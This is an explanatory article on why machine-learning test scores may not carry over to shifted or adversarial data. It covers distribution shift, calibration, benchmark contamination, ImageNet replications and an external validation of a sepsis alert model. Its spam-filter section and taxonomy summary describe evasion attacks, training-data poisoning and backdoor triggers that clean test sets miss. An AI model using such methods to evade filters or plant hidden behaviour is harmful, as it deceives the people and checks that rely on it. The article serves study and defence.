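# Testing machine-learning models against future and malicious data

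## What a test score says about data the model has not yet seen

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. A programmer chooses a function with adjustable parameters, and a learning algorithm adjusts them until the function approximates the link between inputs and outputs in a dataset (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*). Google's image-classification system Inception learned from millions of labelled images in this way. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog or aeroplane.

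Nobody can tell whether a model is any good by inspecting its millions of parameters, so practitioners test it. They keep some examples out of training, called the test set, and count how often the finished model answers them correctly. They use separate examples because a model can memorise every training example and still do no better than guessing on new ones. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Test sets shared by many researchers, known as benchmarks, have become the dominant way to evaluate models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

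People who deploy a model also use its test score to estimate how often it will be right next month on their own data. This estimate is justified only if those data resemble the test set, and they may no longer do so if the data change or somebody manipulates them.

### From the test set to later data

A data distribution describes how likely each kind of input is in a given place and period. For photographs of skin lesions at one clinic, it would include the proportion of malignant lesions, the mix of skin tones and the cameras in use. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that the training data, the test data and all later data come independently from the same distribution. Even if the distribution at the clinic never changes, ten thousand photographs of only a hundred patients violate this assumption because they are not ten thousand independent examples.

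Under this assumption a model f has two error rates:

measured error = (1/n) · Σ 1( f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ )

true error R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ 1( f(x) ≠ y ) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, n is the number of test examples and P is the data distribution. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over P. Users care about the true error, but they can't observe it directly and have to estimate it from a sample. The open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in *Generalization in Classification*, compares this to estimating the average height of a large population without measuring everyone.

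How good is the estimate? Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality in 1963 that limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in lecture notes at Georgia Tech, apply it to a single fixed classifier:

P( | measured error − true error | ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin that holds with 95% probability. For n = 10,000, t² = ln(40) / 20,000 ≈ 0.000184, so t ≈ 0.0136, and the measured accuracy is within about 1.36 percentage points of the true accuracy. If a model scores 95.0% on such a test, its true accuracy is between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

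Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any classifier and any distribution. With 10,000 test examples, it gives a margin of 1.36 points, while the usual normal approximation gives about 0.43 points for a model whose true accuracy is near 95%. The margin shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of examples, so halving Hoeffding's margin to 0.68 points takes 40,000 examples.

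This calculation assumes that the model was fixed before testing. A developer who compares 20 models on one test set, and accepts a 5% risk of a misleading score for each, should expect about one misleading score. Dividing the 5% among all 20 widens the margin to about 1.8 points, which is tolerable. The problem is harder when a developer looks at the score, changes the model and tests again, because the new model then depends on the test set and the calculation no longer applies. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this adaptive overfitting and adds that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic for ordinary practice.

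The other condition, that later data follow P, is one that no number of test examples can secure.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "malignant" with a confidence score of 0.97. That score is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The model computes both the score and the answer from the same fitted parameters, and answers with a score of 0.97 are not guaranteed to be right 97% of the time. A model is well calibrated when its scores match how often its answers are right, which researchers check on test data. Calibration is therefore also an average over a distribution, and can fail when the distribution changes.

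The 95% in the calculation above is how often drawing 10,000 examples and computing a margin would capture the model's true accuracy. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to be right about any single photograph.

A doctor making a decision from one photograph needs good reason to trust the model's output for it. That depends on whether the photograph resembles those in the test set, whether the model does worse than average on this type of lesion, and whether anyone had a reason to alter the image. Neither the model's accuracy nor its score for the photograph measures these things. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) cites research in which added noise made a classifier label a benign skin lesion malignant. On such an image, a score of 0.97 can be close to worthless, even if the model's accuracy was carefully measured at 95%.

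### When the mix of inputs changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone tested a model and the data it meets later. A small calculation shows what it can do. Take a model that is right on 95% of familiar inputs and on 40% of a kind that was absent from the test set. Once the new kind makes up 10% of the traffic, with nothing else altered, the accuracy becomes

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 85.5% + 4.0% = 89.5%.

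The loss of 5.5 points is four times Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 examples. Testing on a million examples from the old distribution would not have predicted this loss, because it would only have measured accuracy on that distribution more precisely. The new average also doesn't show that users with the unfamiliar kind of input get a wrong answer six times in ten.

How well an old test result applies to new data depends on what changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and right answer stays the same, as in the example. In label shift, the classes become more or less frequent while each class looks as it did before, as when an epidemic raises the share of patients with a disease. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania show that under label shift, weighting each old test example by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one gives an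 estimate for the new conditions. This requires knowing the new frequencies. In concept shift, the definitions of the labels themselves can change, as *Dive into Deep Learning* explains in *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Reweighting cannot help when the old answers are no longer right, and the only remedy is new labelled data.

### When someone chooses the inputs

All of these shifts could happen without the model. In spam filtering, the model causes the change, because spammers rewrite blocked messages in whatever way the filter handles worst. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that learning methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

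Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the period, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In the simplest experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, the attack left the spam intact and appended the words with the most negative weights until the total dropped below the threshold. The simulated spammer lost one point for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered spam, so an attack could add up to 20 words.

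The experiment used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. When blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing a spam, the filter missed 94 spams before the attack and all 481 after it. Because the legitimate mail still went through, overall accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 83.3%, which is about what one would get with no filter.

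An average over P is the wrong figure for this situation. Let A(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker can turn x. For a spam in the experiment, A(x) contains the original message and every version with up to 20 added words. For a legitimate message it contains the message alone, since spammers cannot edit other people's mail. The two error rates to compare are then

average error: R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ 1( f(x) ≠ y ) ]

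error under attack: R_A(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ max over x′ in A(x) of 1( f(x′) ≠ y ) ]

Because of the maximum, an input counts as a failure if any permitted version of it fools the model, however rare that version would be in ordinary traffic. R_A is never smaller than R, and a low R puts no useful limit on it. The formula still favors the defender because it draws the starting inputs from P. An attacker who can also choose the starting input needs only one that fails and can send it repeatedly. In the earlier example, someone who knows about the weak kind of input can send only that kind, which lowers accuracy on this traffic from 89.5% to 40%. If the attacker can tell which individual inputs fail and sends only those, accuracy drops to zero, while the test score is still 95%.

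Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack by estimating the probability that each message is camouflaged spam. It missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. This apparent full recovery came in an experiment where the defender knew the attacker's costs and strategy, and the attacker was optimising against the old filter. When both sides took repeated turns, the contest with added words never settled. Words that worked in one round stopped working in the next and then became useful again.

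The attacker also had complete knowledge of the filter, which the researchers conceded was unlikely in practice. Paul Graham, who popularised statistical spam filters, had argued in 2002 that this assumption matters a great deal, because the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work, which spammers cannot know. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on his own filter, POPFile, that he had presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also added a remote image that reported when a message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter.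 He called the attack impractical because it needs 10,000 messages per victim and blocking remote images defeats it.

*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) reported that adding just 50 common English words to a spam got it past the filter SpamBayes, but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had minimal headers, on which most such filters rely heavily. The effect of the attacker's knowledge is easier to see in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), which varied the attack as well as the filter. According to Graham-Cumming, random words failed against naive Bayes, words typical of legitimate mail succeeded, and attacks that used feedback from the filter were very effective.

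### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A result such as "the filter missed 481 of 481" or "0.04% got through" means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for threat models in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues.

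The taxonomy sorts an attacker's goals by the kind of security violation. An integrity violation makes the model give the answers the attacker wants, such as labeling a spam message "legitimate". An availability attack makes the service useless to everyone else, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model.

For what an attacker can change or reach, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities in the case of predictive models such as classifiers:

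- control of part of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to the finished model
- control of the source code
- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see the answers
- a limit on control over labels, which applies when an attacker can insert training examples but cannot decide how they are labelled

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows its training data, architecture and settings, to black-box access, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers to queries, with gray-box attacks in between. Few real attackers have white-box access. According to the taxonomy, the reason to test with it anyway is that it probes a system against worst-case adversaries, and a defence that works only while it stays secret may fail once somebody works it out.

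In these terms, the attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' paper sought an integrity violation, had white-box knowledge, could add up to 20 words to the inputs and could not influence training. Graham-Cumming had the same goal and the same control over inputs, but had to learn from the filter's responses.

A good test score can stop being a guide to later performance because the world changes, even with no attacker involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave this case outside their taxonomy. Someone may also manipulate the input to a finished model, which is called evasion, and the manipulated input is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", admits that it has no settled meaning. He defines it by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, so it covers a spam message with 20 extra words as well as an image with imperceptible changes.

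Someone may also manipulate the training data, which is called data poisoning. The spam literature used "poisoning" loosely for almost any added words, but it includes real cases. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, in a 2004 technical report that Graham-Cumming summarises, added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Poisoning can also undermine the test itself, because the score may look normal if the test examples come from the same manipulated source as the training examples. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, so even a clean test set misses it if no test example contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues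 note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs.

### Testing and verification

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, thought that testing alone could not close the gap between a model's test score and its behavior on unseen data. By testing they mean running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong grounds, ideally a proof, for believing that the system will behave properly across a wide range of conditions, including untried ones. They also distinguish between covering naturally occurring inputs and covering anything an attacker might devise. They consider the usual practice of testing on natural inputs sufficient for traditional machine-learning applications, but security needs verification on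 crafted inputs.

They argue that testing gives a lower bound on failures, whereas security requires an upper bound. Finding n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, but the engineer wants to know that at most n exist. Hoeffding's inequality does give an upper bound, but only on the average error over random draws from P. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random test inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That rate is excellent for ordinary users, but it may leave plenty of failures for an attacker who can search for them, and the attacker may also send inputs that would practically never occur under P.

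Testing a model with attacks instead of random inputs helps but does not remove the difficulty. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a model that withstands one method of constructing adversarial examples may fail against another that takes more computation. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still answers correctly under a specified attack, can therefore overstate how well the model would do against the best attack. Goodfellow and Papernot's essay also recommends their software library of standard attacks. It claims that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows" that a defence is strong, but by their own reasoning it shows only that the attack failed.

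Verification had hardly begun in 2017. The methods that Goodfellow and Papernot surveyed could prove that a classifier gives the same answer to every input within a small distance of one particular input. But nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs that would need such a proof, and a small distance is a convenient substitute for the much larger and more irregular set of changes that should not alter the answer. Eight years later, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues still described most defences as being used because they appear to work, without a proof of security.

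Wing traces the problem to the data. Conventional verification shows that a program M has a property P, often under stated assumptions E about its environment. Logicians write this as E, M ⊨ P, where P is now a property such as "never deadlocks" and no longer a distribution. For a learned model she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for assumptions about data. She divides data into available data, which the developer has for training and testing, and unseen data, which the model must handle without having been trained or tested on it. A test score measures performance on the available data, but not on the unseen data that any promise to users is about.

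Somebody must specify the unseen data, and Wing warns that this could be circular, because the specification may rest on the same assumptions that were used to build the model. She suggests either checking the specification by separate statistical means or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and refining it as counterexamples turn up. Both approaches still require judgement about what to include. Proving a property for all possible distributions would be pointless, because a model is meant to work only on those that real phenomena produce, and the right range depends on the task. A system that recognises cars on the road should give the same answer when a car has a dented door, whereas a system for factory quality control has to detect the dent.

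## ImageNet classifiers on a newly collected test set

The mildest way to check whether a test score carries over to later data is to rebuild the test set from the same source by the same procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image. Every model did clearly worse on the new test sets, even though there was no attacker. If the new sets had matched the originals exactly, the scores should have differed only by sampling error.

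For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from. Two graduate students labelled them, a job that paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr for images from a similar period and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. They then chose ten new images per class to match those frequencies. The new test sets held 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

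| Test set and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet (best model) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

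Across all models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. An earlier replication of CIFAR-10 alone, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had found drops of 4 to 10 points. The ranking barely moved. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model slipped to third. Two straight lines summarise the results well:

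CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

### Luck, overfitting or harder images

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two measured errors into three parts. With P for the distribution behind the old test set and P′ for the one behind the new,

old measured error − new measured error = (old measured error − R_P) + (R_P − R_P′) + (R_P′ − new measured error).

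The last bracketed term is the error from random sampling. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, a slightly tighter limit than Hoeffding's bound gives, and about two points at 99.99%. Sampling error in the new images therefore can't explain an 11-point drop.

The first bracketed term is adaptive overfitting. If it were large, the later models, which had been tuned most on the old test set, should have lost the most accuracy on the new one, and the slope of the line should be below 1. The later models lost less. This is good evidence against the worst form of overfitting, although an equal drop in accuracy for every model would not change the slope, as acknowledged in the paper.

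The remaining explanation is a difference between the distributions. To measure how much the choice of images matters, the team built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on images matched to the original selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the ten most-picked images in each class. This one decision about data cleaning therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best convolutional network (the standard design for image classifiers at the time) and the weakest one after AlexNet.

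Why should models as different as PNASNet and Fisher vectors fall along a line? The paper offers a simple account, which it does not claim to be the true one. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

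accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to a model's accuracy puts it on the probit scale, where it is a linear function of the model's skill. If the new images are harder on average but just as varied, every model drops by the same amount on that scale. A drop of 0.33 would lower PNASNet from 82.9% to 73.2%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 43.4% and Fisher vectors from 35.1% to 23.8%. The measured accuracies were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%, all within about a point of these predictions.

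### How harder images got into the copy

Harder images got into the new test set despite the matching of selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. They compare this to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times in ten flips and so matches the rigged coins, but it will almost certainly land tails at least once in the next ten.

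Unlike the new Flickr candidates, ImageNet's original images had already passed a quality filter. When an original and a candidate both scored 75%, the original's true selection frequency was therefore probably higher and the candidate's probably lower. As a result, the matching selected new images that people recognise less readily than the originals. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new annotators per image, the originals had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new images 80.7%, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. Noisier measurements should increase this bias, and repeating the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten did widen the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

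The researchers then estimated what accuracy would have been on new images with the right frequencies. Reweighting by the frequencies from the 40 annotators cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, brought it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By this last estimate, the bias accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

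The two papers disagree less than they seem to from these numbers. Both attribute most of the ImageNet drop to harder images, and the second shows how those images got in. But the correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This weakens the argument against overfitting, because a slope of about 1, unlike one clearly above 1, is what we would see if overfitting were either absent or equal for all models. Engstrom and colleagues cannot tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from overfitting and how much from other differences between the sets. Their model also ignores that some annotators pick more images than others, which could explain more of the gap. The correction does not apply to the CIFAR-10 drop, since it concerns only the ImageNet matching.

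### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the straight lines also hold for larger shifts than a careful copy of the test set. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data, both on the probit scale. On many shifts the points formed a line. R², the share of variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the ImageNet copy and 0.984 for satellite images taken years after the training images and scored on the worst-performing region. Larger models, longer training or more data like the original training data moved a classifier along the line but not off it.

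Theory guaranteed much less. The classical bound limits the difference between old and new accuracy to some measure of distance between the two distributions, but allows any pattern within that limit.

The exceptions matter more to anyone about to deploy a model. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, R² was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 among models trained from scratch. The worst case was Camelyon17, a task of finding breast cancer in tissue images, where the new data came from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

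Miller and colleagues partly explain why the line appears. In a simplified setting with normally distributed data, they prove that it appears when the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers, and that it can break if the shift changes the correlations among input features. When they tested this on CIFAR-10, adding ordinary random noise to the images gave an R² of 0.44, and adding noise with the same correlations as the images gave 0.93. The independence condition also fails if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that the relation can reverse when the training data are noisy and many features are irrelevant, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

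Even if models' accuracies on the old and new distributions fall exactly on a line, fitting that line requires testing several models on labelled data from the new distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating the new accuracy without those labels, from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data. This method works where accuracies follow a line, so it has the same exceptions as the linear trend.

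### Models with the same score

A line fitted to the scores of thousands of models also helps little in choosing among models with equal old scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Such models may still behave differently on other data, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

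In their clearest experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical code and data. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. On ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ImageNet score was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual settings, the copies had similar overall accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

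This is compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. Their models differ by tens of points in accuracy on the old test set, which is enough for the trend to show. Among copies that differ by a tenth of a point, the random seed matters more than that difference.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. On a type of camera absent from training, the copies differed from one another more than they did on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. These are laboratory tests on held-out data, not records of deployed systems, but a clinic could easily have a type of camera that was absent from training.

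The paper distinguishes this problem from a more familiar one. Surgeons often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier trained on such photographs learns to rely on the ink because it predicts the answer in training. Every copy will then fail in the same way once the ink is gone. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may already produce some copies that would work, and the developer needs a further test to find them. The paper calls these stress tests and describes three kinds: accuracy within subgroups, accuracy on deliberately shifted data, and comparisons of inputs that differ in only one respect.

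### Calibration error after a shift

If accuracy may fall, it would help if confidence scores fell with it, since a doctor could then set aside the doubtful cases. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers with a confidence score of 90%. On the test set 900 of them are right, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. On shifted data 700 are right, and the gap is 20 points. Real models give many different scores, so researchers sort N answers into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and average the gaps:

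expected calibration error = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) · | accuracy(Bₛ) − mean confidence(Bₛ) |

If the 1,000 shifted answers are half of the total and the other half are perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is 10 points. Predictions can have a low calibration error and still be useless. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, which penalises such forecasts.

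*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, often worked best. A network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before softmax is applied. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which class ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the T that gives the highest probability to the right answers in a set of held-out labelled examples.

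In a two-class classifier, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 between the raw scores. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 2.6 reduces the difference to 0.85, which corresponds to a confidence of 70%. This temperature would correct the confidence in the example above, but nobody could find it from the old test set, where 90% was already correct and the best T was therefore 1.

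Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared the calibration of temperature scaling with that of other methods, including ensembles and dropout, on distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. They used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks (ten in this study) trained from different random starts. Dropout runs one network many times, with random parts switched off each time, and averages the results. The table gives the median calibration error across the distortions, in points, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

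| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but less as the distortions grew. Ensembles performed best on distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When the researchers scrambled some of the categories in data about ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse than no correction (11.3 points against 9.7), and ensembles were no better calibrated than the uncorrected model. In a test on DNA sequences, some from bacteria absent from training, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

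### Confidence in current models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models, unlike those of 2019, tend to be underconfident, and that shifts harm their calibration much less. On some real-world shifts, their calibration even improved. This may be partly because the models start out underconfident. A model that gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time becomes better calibrated if its accuracy drops to 80%, although its users are worse off.

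Temperature scaling remains unreliable under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models for satellite images and fitted the temperature on clean images. Under moderate cloud, one model's calibration error was 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after it. A different kind of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but none of the study's three methods fully restored calibration. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead resets the temperature on the new, unlabelled data so that a large general model's probabilities are close to those of a smaller specialised one. The specialised model is usually somewhat overconfident under shift too, so it is an imperfect reference.

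A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it computes for its output or through a number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the written number can be more reliable in models tuned with human feedback. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the written numbers of 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly.

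Errors can be far larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical questions and then had it try. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%, or about nine. The estimates still had some value for ranking, since about 71% of the time a problem it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't. A user could rely on them to choose which problems the model tries first, but not as actual probabilities of success.

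### Test questions in the training data

Researchers ran the replications because they suspected overfitting through reuse of the test set. Language models face a more serious problem, called contamination, because they train on text from the web, which may include the test questions and their answers. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and training data from the same source as the test.

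*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large public collection of training data for questions from well-known tests. It flagged 27.7% of the items in MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A match does not prove that a particular model learned the answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models with and without copies of a mathematics test in their training data. By its estimate, a single copy pushed the models' error below the level that unlimited training on clean data could reach. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models remains unknown.

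*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some published base models, the raw models on which others build, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those items on 20 benchmarks, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. On ImageNet, the ranking held although the scores did not, so the reassuring 2019 result does not carry over to these models.

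One way to make contamination less likely is to write new questions and keep them secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, publishes its results and a few examples but not the test set, which makes independent checking harder. If a model does worse on new questions, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Matching the two sets for difficulty with a few noisy ratings can itself create a gap in scores, which is the problem Engstrom and colleagues found.

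## A hospital sepsis alert outside its developer's data

Recht and colleagues tried to keep their new test sets as close as possible to the originals. A hospital that installs a software company's prediction model cannot do this, because its patients, its routines and even its definition of the disease may differ from those in the company's tests. Hundreds of US hospitals faced this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model.

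Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and doctors often struggle to recognise it as it develops. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum into a score, here from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

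Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three healthcare organisations, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that this range was a 95% confidence interval and that Epic gave no single best estimate.

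The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so it does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is.

### Why only 12% of the alerts were right

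External validation means testing a model on data from a place that took no part in its development. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which gave the following results.

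| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alert, here 843 / 2,552 = 33%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 843 / 6,971 = 12%. Staff would therefore have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes.

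Precision is low partly because sepsis is rare. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the sensitivity and f the share of other patients who trigger a false alert, then

precision = s·p / ( s·p + f·(1 − p) ) = 0.330 × 0.066 / ( 0.330 × 0.066 + 0.171 × 0.934 ) ≈ 0.12.

Even if the model had caught all 2,552 sepsis cases with the same number of false alerts, its precision would have been only 29%. It was also poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The chance of sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12.1% for patients with an alert, and 5.4% for those without one.

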